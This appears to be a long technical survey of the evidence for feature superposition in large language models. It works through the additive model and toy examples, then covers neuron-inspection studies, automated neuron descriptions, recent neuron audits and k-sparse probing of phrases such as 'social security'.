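# Empirical Evidence of Superposition in Large Language Models

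## What the superposition claim says and what would prove it

Superposition in a neural network means representing more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". The superposition hypothesis holds that networks make room for the extra features by giving them overlapping directions. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does from its internal computations. If the hypothesis is true of large language models, researchers mostly can't find what a model has learned by examining single neurons, and have to search for directions across many neurons. Much current work relies on this assumption. Yet in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis,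 not an established fact".

### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Social security" makes two tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which splits into "Har" and "vard" when no space precedes it. At every token position, the model carries a vector (a list of numbers) that researchers call the residual stream. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately.

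An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix, which usually produces a much longer vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. ReLU, the simplest such function, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A second matrix brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. "Neuron" here means one coordinate of the long vector just after the nonlinearity, so the coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons.

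"Feature" is harder to define. Gurnee and colleagues use it to mean a property of the input that most people would recognize. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, allow any function that assigns a number to a text, whether or not some model computes it. Barez and colleagues require a structure in the activations that predicts a concept and also affects what the model does with it. These definitions may give different counts, which matters because the hypothesis is about how many features there are.

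Nearly every version of the hypothesis makes two assumptions. The first is that a feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of numbers that appears in the activation vector, scaled by how strongly the feature is present. This assumption has known exceptions, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings. The second is sparsity, meaning that each feature is zero on nearly all inputs. For example, few passages of text concern beekeeping, few contain code written in Go, and hardly any do both.

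### The additive model and interference

Suppose a layer has m dimensions and the model represents n features in it. Let fᵢ be the value of feature i on some input, and wᵢ its direction. The additive model states that the activation vector h is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) build their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, on this equation. They also allow a leftover term for whatever the listed features do not explain, and one should expect that term in a real model.

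A linear readout, or linear probe, estimates feature i by taking the dot product of h with some readout direction vᵢ. Putting the sum in place of h gives

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

where the sum runs over every feature j other than i. The term with fᵢ is the signal. Everything in the sum is interference, the error that comes from other active features. If vᵢ·wᵢ is 1 and vᵢ·wⱼ is 0.1, then feature j at full strength looks to this probe like feature i at one tenth of its strength.

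The direction used to read out a feature can differ from the feature's own direction. Garg and colleagues give an example of two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not perpendicular. A probe perpendicular to the "happy" direction still reads "cat" without interference, and a probe perpendicular to the "cat" direction does the same for "happy". In a plane, this is possible for any two directions that do not lie on the same line. So a pair of overlapping directions does not by itself show that a layer has run out of dimensions. But once n exceeds m, no choice of probes can eliminate every interference term.

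At most m directions can be exactly perpendicular to each other in m dimensions, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with m. The overlaps between nearly perpendicular directions cause small errors, and sparsity limits how many of these add up. If at most k features are active at once and every overlap is smaller than ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. Garg and colleagues used this argument to prove that a width proportional to k² log n is enough for a linear readout of n features, with a constant that depends on ε. They also proved that nearly this much width is necessary. Readouts that solve an optimization problem can work with a width of about k log(n/k). These theorems show that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, but it takes experiments to find out whether training leads a language model to do so.

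### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of superposition has two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The features have opposite directions, so the activation is h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) reads out the first feature, and ReLU(−h) reads out the second.

| f₁ | f₂ | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
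| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | p² |

The readout is wrong only in the last row, where both features are present and cancel, so it reports neither. This happens with probability p², or once in ten thousand inputs if each feature is present in one in a hundred. Shi and colleagues calculate R², the share of each feature's variance that the readout explains. The mean squared error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so R² = 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 when p is 0.01 and 0.75 when p is 0.2. Keeping one feature and always reporting the other as absent would give a total squared error of p, compared with 2p² for sharing, so with these readouts sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half.

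The best linear readout does worse than the ReLU when features are rare. The covariance of f₁ with h is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is twice that, because f₁ and f₂ contribute equally to it. The squared correlation is therefore exactly 1/2 for any p. However rare the features become, a linear readout leaves half the variance of each one unexplained, because it can't set the negative values of h to zero. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that the next layer, which has a nonlinearity, could recover almost perfectly.

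The two halves add up to one, the maximum for one dimension. For uncorrelated features, the R² scores of the best linear readouts can never sum to more than m, the number of dimensions. This is compatible with the theorem of Garg and colleagues, under which a linear readout can handle far more features than dimensions, because they measure error differently. They require the reading to be within ε of the true value on every sufficiently sparse input, and do not divide the error by the variance. A layer can therefore pass their test and fail one based on R². For example, a feature present once in a thousand inputs has a variance of about 0.001. If a probe's readings are typically off by 0.1, its mean squared error is about 0.01, ten times the variance, so its R² is very poor. A threshold at 0.5 would still give the right yes-or-no answer nearly every time.

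Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features. *Alternating* interference arises when one feature is present and the other absent, and the model has to avoid mistaking one for the other. The ReLU removes this interference here. *Simultaneous* interference arises when both features are present, as in the last row of the table. It is much harder to remove, but when features are rare and independent it is also much less frequent than alternating interference. Some features can never occur together. For example, a token that completes "social security" does not also complete "prime factors". This makes such word sequences a natural place to look for superposition.

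In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into a shorter vector and then reconstruct them. One experiment used 20 features and a vector of 5 dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the five most important, in perpendicular directions. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, at first in opposite pairs like the one above.

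### Two features rotated over two neurons

The other example has as many dimensions as features and looks, neuron by neuron, a good deal messier. Take two features that each had a neuron to themselves, and rotate their directions by 45 degrees. The two neurons, a and b, now have the values

a = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and b = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Both neurons change when either feature changes. Someone who inspected neuron b alone would find it active on French text and again on, say, recipes, and would conclude that it has two unrelated meanings. But the directions of the two features are still perpendicular, and nothing has gone missing: (a + b)/√2 gives back f₁ exactly and (b − a)/√2 gives back f₂. There is no interference and no superposition, just a poor choice of axes. (Neuron a takes negative values here, which a real ReLU would not allow. That turns out to matter, and comes up again below.)

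### Polysemantic neurons, distributed features and superposition

The rotated example separates three terms that people often run together.

A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated properties, and *monosemantic* if it responds to one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs.

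A feature has a *distributed representation* if its direction involves several neurons instead of lining up with one. Rotation alone can cause this, and so can composition. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains composition with colored shapes. A network with one set of neurons for colors and another for shapes represents a green square by activating its "green" and "square" neurons together. The green square is spread across two neurons, but each neuron has one clear meaning, and the color and shape features don't overlap.

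*Superposition* means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. At least some neurons must then be polysemantic, meaning that they represent more than one feature. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which they arose even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. Superposition does not strictly require features to be distributed across neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons, each representing one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Together they represent 200 features, each confined to a single neuron, and the model can tell which meaning applies from whether the surrounding text is code or fiction.

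These properties therefore require different amounts of evidence. One neuron with two unrelated meanings is enough to show polysemanticity, and one feature that needs five neurons is enough to show a distributed representation. Gurnee and colleagues call both of these local notions. Superposition is a global property of the whole layer, and showing it conclusively requires identifying more features than the layer has dimensions. Polysemantic neurons are common in language models, but finding more of them would not prove superposition, because the layer might still have enough dimensions for all its features, with the features not lining up with individual neurons.

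### Storage and computation

The superposition claim also depends on which vector it describes. In *bottleneck superposition*, a vector holds more features than it has dimensions, after earlier layers have computed those features. The residual stream is the main candidate, and Gurnee and colleagues expect the same in the smaller vectors inside attention layers. These vectors compress the features, and later layers must be able to recover them. In *neuron superposition*, an MLP layer computes more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps compute several on average. This claim is more demanding and less well understood, because the features pass through a nonlinearity while they overlap. Evidence that the residual stream stores features in superposition does not show that neurons compute them in superposition.

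The nonlinearity also makes the neuron axes special. Rotating every vector in the residual stream by the same amount, and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged (apart from a few side effects of how training software works). No axis is special there, so it is not surprising to find a coordinate with mixed meanings. An MLP layer does not permit this rotation, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU would leave both features intact if each had its own neuron, but not if it is applied after the rotation in the rotated example. The first feature alone then gives neuron values of (0.71, 0.71), which pass through unchanged. The second alone gives (−0.71, 0.71), which becomes (0, 0.71), so the two patterns are no longer perpendicular. Both features together give (0, 1.41), and so does the second feature alone at twice its strength.

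Interpretability researchers call such axes a *privileged basis*. Training somewhat favors features that align with these axes, so polysemantic neurons in an MLP layer need an explanation. Superposition is one candidate, but training doesn't guarantee alignment, and features may fail to align with the neurons for other reasons.

### Where the hypothesis came from

The idea is older than large language models. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. They argued that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses (the garment, the drawn match, the physical act) would have if each were a separate word, with weights that follow how often each sense occurs. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous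 ones and compared the resulting vectors with the predicted sums. With a thousand merged pairs, the average cosine similarity for one standard type of embedding was 0.91. They also broke the word vectors down into sparse combinations of about 2,000 shared directions, many of which correspond to recognizable topics. These results are good evidence that the senses of a word add together in its fixed vector, but they don't cover the activations that a language model computes as it processes a sentence.

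Olah and colleagues used the word "superposition" in 2020 to describe how an image network spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably to fit more features in. Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis its present form two years later. They wrote that they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network, and that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their own.

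### What a direct demonstration needs

The toy demonstration was convincing partly because the experimenters had written the list of features themselves, so they could look up each feature's direction and check each reading against the true value. To do the same for a language model, a researcher would have to specify several things in advance.

The first thing to specify is the layer and the exact vector within it, because the number of features needed to prove superposition depends on how many dimensions that vector has. An MLP layer usually has far more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so a list of features long enough to prove superposition in the residual stream may be too short to prove it in the neurons.

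The next requirement is a list of features, with a way to tell from the text alone what value each should have. Combinations of other features can inflate this list. If a model represents "French" and "Spanish" along two perpendicular directions, a linear probe can also read "French or Spanish" perfectly, which gives three named features in two dimensions without superposition. Olah similarly describes a network with one neuron for every combination of color and shape. A probe for "red" would succeed by adding up the red neurons, but Olah thinks such a network has no "red" feature.

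Correlated features raise the same difficulty less obviously. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that when the values of many features vary along only a few underlying dimensions, a plain linear readout can recover all of them from a vector with fewer dimensions than features. The overlap between features then helps reconstruction. In their experiments with word occurrences, for example, the presence of "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". They call this linear superposition. It is a weaker finding than what most people mean by superposition, because the layer need not hold more independent quantities than it has dimensions. A count of recovered features should therefore come with a measure of how independently they vary.

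The researcher must also say which readouts are allowed and how much error is tolerable. The two features on a line can be recovered with a ReLU but not with a linear probe, and a rare feature can have a small absolute error even when most of its variance is unexplained. If any readout is allowed, a powerful enough probe may compute the feature from other information in the vector instead of reading it directly. A linear map followed by a ReLU is a reasonable compromise because it is close to what the next MLP layer could do in one step.

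Prieto and colleagues define a set of features as being in superposition when each overlaps with at least one other and a single decoder recovers all of them to within the tolerance. Shi and colleagues point out that a set with fewer features than dimensions can satisfy this definition, so they also divide the number of recovered features by the number of dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, this ratio is above 1. For a residual stream 512 numbers wide, that means the permitted readout must recover at least 513 features that are not just combinations of one another, on text that was not used to fit it. Passing this test would show that the features can be decoded, but not that the model uses them. Testing whether it does requires changing a feature inside the model and observing the effect on its output.

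Listing a language model's features is the hard part, and nobody has a complete inventory. Researchers either choose properties by hand and probe for them one at a time, or use a method such as a sparse autoencoder to find candidate features in the activations. With the second approach, they have to show that the candidates are features of the model and not products of the method.

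## Inspecting neurons for unrelated responses

The simplest way to look for superposition in a language model is to pick one neuron, collect texts that activate it, and look for something they have in common. This requires no list of features. If the texts fall into groups that seem unrelated, the neuron is polysemantic. Such neurons led Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, to look for features in directions across many neurons instead, and much of the field did the same. The methods for judging a neuron have since changed a good deal, and so have the results.

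### How researchers judge a neuron

The usual first step is to run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token, and read the twenty or so passages where it was highest. Gurnee and colleagues show how misleading this can be with neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model from a family released by the research group EleutherAI. Across ten billion tokens of training text, 16 of the neuron's top 20 activations fall on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). The neuron also activates on the second word of "prime factors", on "International Coven", and on many other short sequences with no obvious connection to German or to one another, so someone who read only the top passages would mistake it for a neuron for a German word.

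Twenty tokens out of ten billion are a tiny sample from the extreme end of the neuron's activation range. If one meaning activates the neuron slightly more strongly than the others, examples of it can fill nearly the whole list. The list also depends on the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that a coordinate of the internal vectors in BERT, an earlier language model, could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another.

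A better procedure is to divide the activations into bands, from barely active to the maximum, and read some passages from each. Another is to average the neuron's activation over all occurrences of each token in the vocabulary. Both can reveal responses missing from a top-20 list. The lower bands are hard to interpret, though, because it is often unclear whether weak activations affect the model at all. Rare responses are also still easy to miss. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that distinguished the titles of scientific papers from randomly chosen other tokens with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, and 1 is perfect). Yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare in ordinary text that a random sample includes few of them.

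The third method uses a language model instead of a human reader and tests its descriptions by prediction. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of each neuron, such as "days of the week", from examples of its activations. GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. A score near 1 means that the description predicts the neuron well on the tested text, so the score's meaning depends on how that text was chosen. For GPT-2 XL, the main model in the project, the test used five examples with top activations and five random examples per neuron.

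### How common mixed responses are

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the earliest counts of the patterns that activate individual neurons in a language model. The researchers chose ten neurons at random from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, and retrieved the 25 text prefixes that activated each neuron most. Human annotators then wrote down every pattern that recurred in at least three of the 25, and found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron. Some patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word, while others were topics, such as television shows.

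This number may be higher than the number of unrelated meanings, because two patterns can describe the same passages or be variants of one idea, and the annotators did not have to decide whether patterns belonged together. It may also be too low, because the annotators saw only top examples and may well have missed patterns that activate the neuron less strongly.

Bills and colleagues generated a description for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. Only 5,203 of the descriptions, or 1.7%, explained at least half the variance in the neuron's activations on the test examples (a correlation of about 0.7). In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes this as the project's most generous measure.

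A neuron can score badly because it has several meanings, because it has one meaning that GPT-4 failed to spot, or because GPT-4 predicted its token-by-token activations poorly from a correct description. The 1.7% therefore measures how well 2023 methods could describe neurons in a few words, and the other 98.3% are not necessarily polysemantic.

It may also be too high, given how generous the test was. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined 300 descriptions chosen at random from the project's best, the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron activated. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and checked whether the description covered them. On average,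 the neurons activated on 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the strings that activated the neurons. The neuron for "days of the week", for example, responded in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday. Within this group, descriptions that Bills and colleagues had scored higher did not do better on the new test (correlation −0.1).

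To explain how a bad description can get a high score, Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but is described as "2000 and 2001". The scoring procedure would detect the error only if "2001" appeared among the random examples. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is about half a percent.

The stricter test is also biased, because it counts a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, so a faint response counts as much as a strong one. Some strings that didn't fit a neuron's description may have activated it too weakly to affect anything. Much of the disagreement between older and newer surveys comes from whether they count such weak activations.

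Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses neurons as their descriptions suggest. For a neuron described as "years", they gave the model the prompt "The year after Y is" with different years, and replaced the neuron's value on one prompt with its value on another. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found little or no such effect across the neurons they tested. This is evidence against the descriptions, but a neuron can contribute to a behavior even if removing it alone has little effect. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) identifies six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, that favor words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them hardly affects the prediction, but removing all six changes it drastically.

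Some later methods do not assume that a neuron has a single description. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several language model agents to split a neuron's activations into separate meanings and revise the description of each one. In three open models, the resulting descriptions predicted activations better than descriptions written in a single pass. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports that a unit labeled monosemantic by earlier automated work responds to several distinct concepts. These results support the view that mixed responses are real and that single descriptions can hide them. However, a longer description can fit the data more easily, so a better score is weaker evidence of several meanings than the new concepts themselves.

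### Neurons that seem to have one meaning

Some neurons look monosemantic, and the best examples respond to the kind of text in the input. Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that predict the language of a passage, the programming language of a source file, or the collection that a document came from. They found neurons for French, for the programming language Go, and for documents from the US patent office, among others. They then recorded activations on every token to check that the French neuron, for example, did not respond only to French nouns. The Go neuron, found in a model with one billion parameters, activates on the keyword "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages have that keyword.

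To test whether the model uses these neurons, they set one neuron at a time to zero on all text and measured the change in the model's prediction loss. The loss increased on the kind of text the neuron responds to and stayed nearly the same on other text. In the model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%.

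This drop could occur even if the neuron in the larger model has no more meanings, because a model with more than forty times as many neurons can divide the same work among several of them or do part of it elsewhere. The drop still makes the experiment less informative in large models, because a small effect is harder to tell apart from the effect of removing a neuron that has many minor uses.

Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are monosemantic, but stress that this is extremely difficult to prove. The French neuron also activates on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons are inactive inside comments. Whether these count as exceptions depends on how one defines "French" and "code". A neuron could also have a second meaning that is very rare. If it had an extra use on one token in a million, it would still appear to leave the loss on other text unchanged, and random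 samples would almost certainly miss that use. The evidence therefore shows that these neurons have one dominant role, which is a slightly weaker claim than monosemanticity.

Such neurons also do not contradict the superposition hypothesis. In the toy models, common and important features got their own dimensions, while rarer ones shared. The language of a passage matters for every token in it, so we would expect the model to protect it from interference. It would be a problem for the hypothesis if nearly all neurons were like this, including those for rare features.

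*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points and found that 1 to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that activated on the same inputs. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation. Such shared neurons are hard to explain if features always settle in arbitrary combinations of neurons, because the combinations should then differ from run to run. The other 95% or more may be arbitrary mixtures of features, or the models may distribute similar computations across their neurons in different ways.

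### Surveys of neurons in current models

In most current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers and can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Researchers call these two sides the neuron's poles. Cammarata, who helped start the 2023 project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

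The increase from 1.7% to 90% has several causes. The models changed, the tools are much better, and the standard is different. A neuron with one main function and some offshoots passes the new audit but could easily have failed the old one. Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and advises treating it as a rough indication.

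A high share of clean poles is compatible with superposition because the audit counts poles instead of neurons. If a neuron has one job on its positive pole and an unrelated job on its negative pole, the audit counts two clean poles. Yet the neuron represents two features in one dimension, which is the smallest example of superposition. If most neurons in a layer were like that, and no job appeared twice, the layer would represent nearly twice as many features as it has neurons.

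*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons. The paper sorts each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, rather than by whether the activating texts have similar meanings. It finds that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with nearly all the causal importance, though some are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes, which may be related to spelling.

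Tigges and colleagues also had research agents write a description of each neuron. A judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time. This result is not directly comparable to the apparently much weaker one from Huang and colleagues, because the tests differ. The judge only had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, almost any passage that mentions the Rocky Mountains will stand out. Huang and colleagues also counted every activation above zero, while Tigges and colleagues concentrate on strong ones, which have most of the influence on the rest of the network.

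Goodfire supports this choice with an experiment. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the routed groups to zero at each token increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, points out that the experiment left untouched one group of neurons that is on for every token. Once this group is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. The reply also reports that in two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity comes from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. That check has not yet been run on the model Goodfire used, and a planned labeling study to test the 90% figure has not been run either.

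Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge neurons by what they add to the model's output. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates on a question about password-cracking tools and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model toward the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist, though it would look polysemantic from its inputs alone. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is good evidence that many mixed inputs share a single output. Because the measurement covers one occasion at a time, it does not rule out a neuron with unrelated concepts on its two poles, which can never be active together.

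Early reactions to Cammarata's essay were mixed. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked on the tests by Huang and colleagues, called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a coauthor of the study of context neurons, found it interesting but not a significant update. Both commented before the technical companion appeared.

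### What mixed neurons imply about superposition

A short calculation shows what is missing between a count of mixed neurons and a proof of superposition. Let a layer have m neurons and n features. Let s be the average number of features that a neuron takes part in, and r the average number of neurons that take part in a feature. Counting the pairs of neurons and features from either side gives ms = nr, so

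n/m = s/r

Inspecting neurons one by one gives an estimate of s, the average number of features per neuron, but superposition requires s to be greater than r, the average number of neurons per feature. In both earlier examples s is 2, but r is 2 for the two features rotated over two neurons and 1 for the imagined neurons that combine Python code with romance novels, so only the second example involves superposition. Geva and colleagues found 3.6 patterns per neuron. If these were all distinct features, they would imply superposition only if the average feature involved fewer than 3.6 neurons. Researchers therefore also need to know how features spread over neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found at least one feature, the phrase "social security", that took three neurons to pick out cleanly.

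Rotation is the rival explanation in which s and r are equal. It may seem unlikely in an MLP layer, where the nonlinearity favors features that line up with neurons, but a layer can have good reasons to mix its inputs. Consider a network that has to multiply two numbers x and y. A natural method uses the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

with some neurons responding to x + y and others to x − y. Each of them changes with both inputs and might look polysemantic. There are only two inputs, though, and nothing has run out of room. One could equally say that the sum and the difference are the features, and that the observer started with the wrong list.

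Features can also end up sharing a neuron by accident, which is how Lecomte and others got polysemantic neurons without superposition in small networks. Training begins from random weights, so each feature starts out slightly stronger in some neurons than in others. Pressure toward sparse activations then concentrates each feature in the neuron where it started out strongest, and sometimes this is the same neuron for two features. If 1,000 features each settled on one of 4,000 neurons at random, about 125 pairs of features would share a neuron, even though at least 3,000 neurons would have no feature at all. When two features in the same neuron seldom occur together, training puts little pressure on the network to separate them. This could account for some of the polysemantic neurons in language models, and inspecting a neuron's activations cannot distinguish accidental sharing from sharing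 that saves space.

In another case, sharing a neuron between tokens lowers the loss without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose the next token is A, B, C or D with equal probability. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A with certainty when it is on and must guess among the other three tokens when it is off. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favors the neuron that mixes A and B. An observer would call this neuron polysemantic if A and B had nothing in common. Yet the model can't distinguish A from B, so it has stored one odd feature, "A or B", rather than two features in one dimension.

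Cammarata proposes that many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated features actually respond to related ones. The superposition hypothesis predicts that features share a neuron because they do not interfere, regardless of their meaning. Cammarata instead describes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern during training and then extends to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the abbreviation "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" but is what "diy" stands for. Cammarata similarly proposes that the well-known image neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have.

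Spelling may account for another part of the overlap. In nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that two uses of the same word with different meanings share more neurons than two different words with the same meaning. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and money may simply be a neuron for the word. The paper argues that researchers have to subtract this effect before they attribute the remaining overlap to superposition, but does not deny that superposition exists.

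All such explanations are hard to trust because people are good at finding a connection once they look for one. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the texts that scored highest on a random direction in BERT seemed about as coherent as those that scored highest on a single coordinate. These were coordinates of BERT's token vectors, not MLP neurons, so there was less reason to expect them to be special. Still, the impression that a neuron's texts belong together is weak evidence that the neuron has one meaning. A fairer test would give raters groups of texts from one neuron and groups assembled from different neurons, without telling them which is which, and see whether they find the first kind more closely related.

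Related responses make a neuron easier to understand, but they can still be separate features. If later layers can use other neurons to tell "iy" from "do it yourself", the layer represents both, however closely related they are. Some neurons also still look arbitrary. Neuron 111 in Pythia-70M responds to a long list of sequences, and nobody has yet offered a common theme for them. It belongs to an early layer of a very small model, where the shortage of neurons should be greatest, while the audits by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues concern models several hundred times larger.

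Finding that neurons don't respond to unrelated inputs would also give us little evidence about superposition in the residual stream. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because interference would create too much noise if superposition were everywhere.

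## Probing for features spread over several neurons

Counting a neuron's meanings gives only s in the ratio n/m = s/r. To estimate r, the average number of neurons that take part in a feature, researchers have to start from a feature and look for its neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did this with *k-sparse probing*. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons to predict whether a named feature is present. If the best single neuron predicts a feature badly and the best three together predict it well, the feature is probably spread over several neurons, though superposition is only one possible reason.

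### How to build a sparse probe

The first step is to collect labeled examples, and the hardest part is choosing the negative ones. For example, the feature might be "this is the name of a politician". If the negatives are all names of people who aren't politicians, a neuron that responds to politics in general will seem to detect the feature. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron that responds to people will also seem to detect it, because few random tokens are names. Each kind of negative example rules out one alternative explanation, so alternatives that nobody considered remain possible.

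The researcher then runs the model on the examples and records the activation of every neuron in one layer. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the passage. They found the context neurons for French and Go this way. For a phrase, they used the activations at its last token, the first position where the model has access to the whole phrase.

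The next step is to choose the k neurons. Trying every combination is impractical, since a layer with 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion sets of three. The simplest shortcut scores each neuron by the difference between its average activation on positive and on negative examples, and keeps the k highest. Another trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest coefficients, retrains, and repeats. Gurnee and colleagues also ran an exact search for the best set, restricted to 50 promising neurons and one minute of computing time. At k = 8, the exact search reached an average F1 score of 0.90, while the difference in means reached 0.89 in less than a hundredth of the time.

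The last step fits a fresh logistic regression to the chosen neurons alone and tests it on text held back from the fitting. *Precision* is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the true positives that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As a baseline, the same comparison included probes on randomly chosen neurons, which averaged F1 scores of 0.57 with one neuron and 0.76 with eight. A good score from eight neurons may therefore show only that information about the feature is spread throughout the layer.

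### "Social security" and twenty other phrases

To look for superposition, Gurnee and colleagues chose two-word phrases that mean something different from either word alone. They took the thousand most common word pairs in a large text collection, dropped those in which one word strongly predicts the other, and picked 21 by hand, including "prime factors", "living room" and "blood pressure". For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages that end with it, 4,000 that end with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that end with its second word preceded by a different word.

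The second set of negatives matters most. A neuron that responds to the word "security" would look like a good detector of "social security" if the negatives were random text, but it also responds to "national security". Such neurons are common in early layers. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* compared the effects of word form and meaning on neuron overlap in GPT-2 and found that the excess due to word form fell from 0.74 of the full range in early layers to 0.29 in late ones.

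In several Pythia models, the probes found many single neurons that distinguished a phrase from these negatives almost perfectly. Gurnee and colleagues then recorded the same neurons on a much wider range of text and found that they were active on many unrelated word sequences. This search found neuron 111 in Pythia-70M, the one with the German words.

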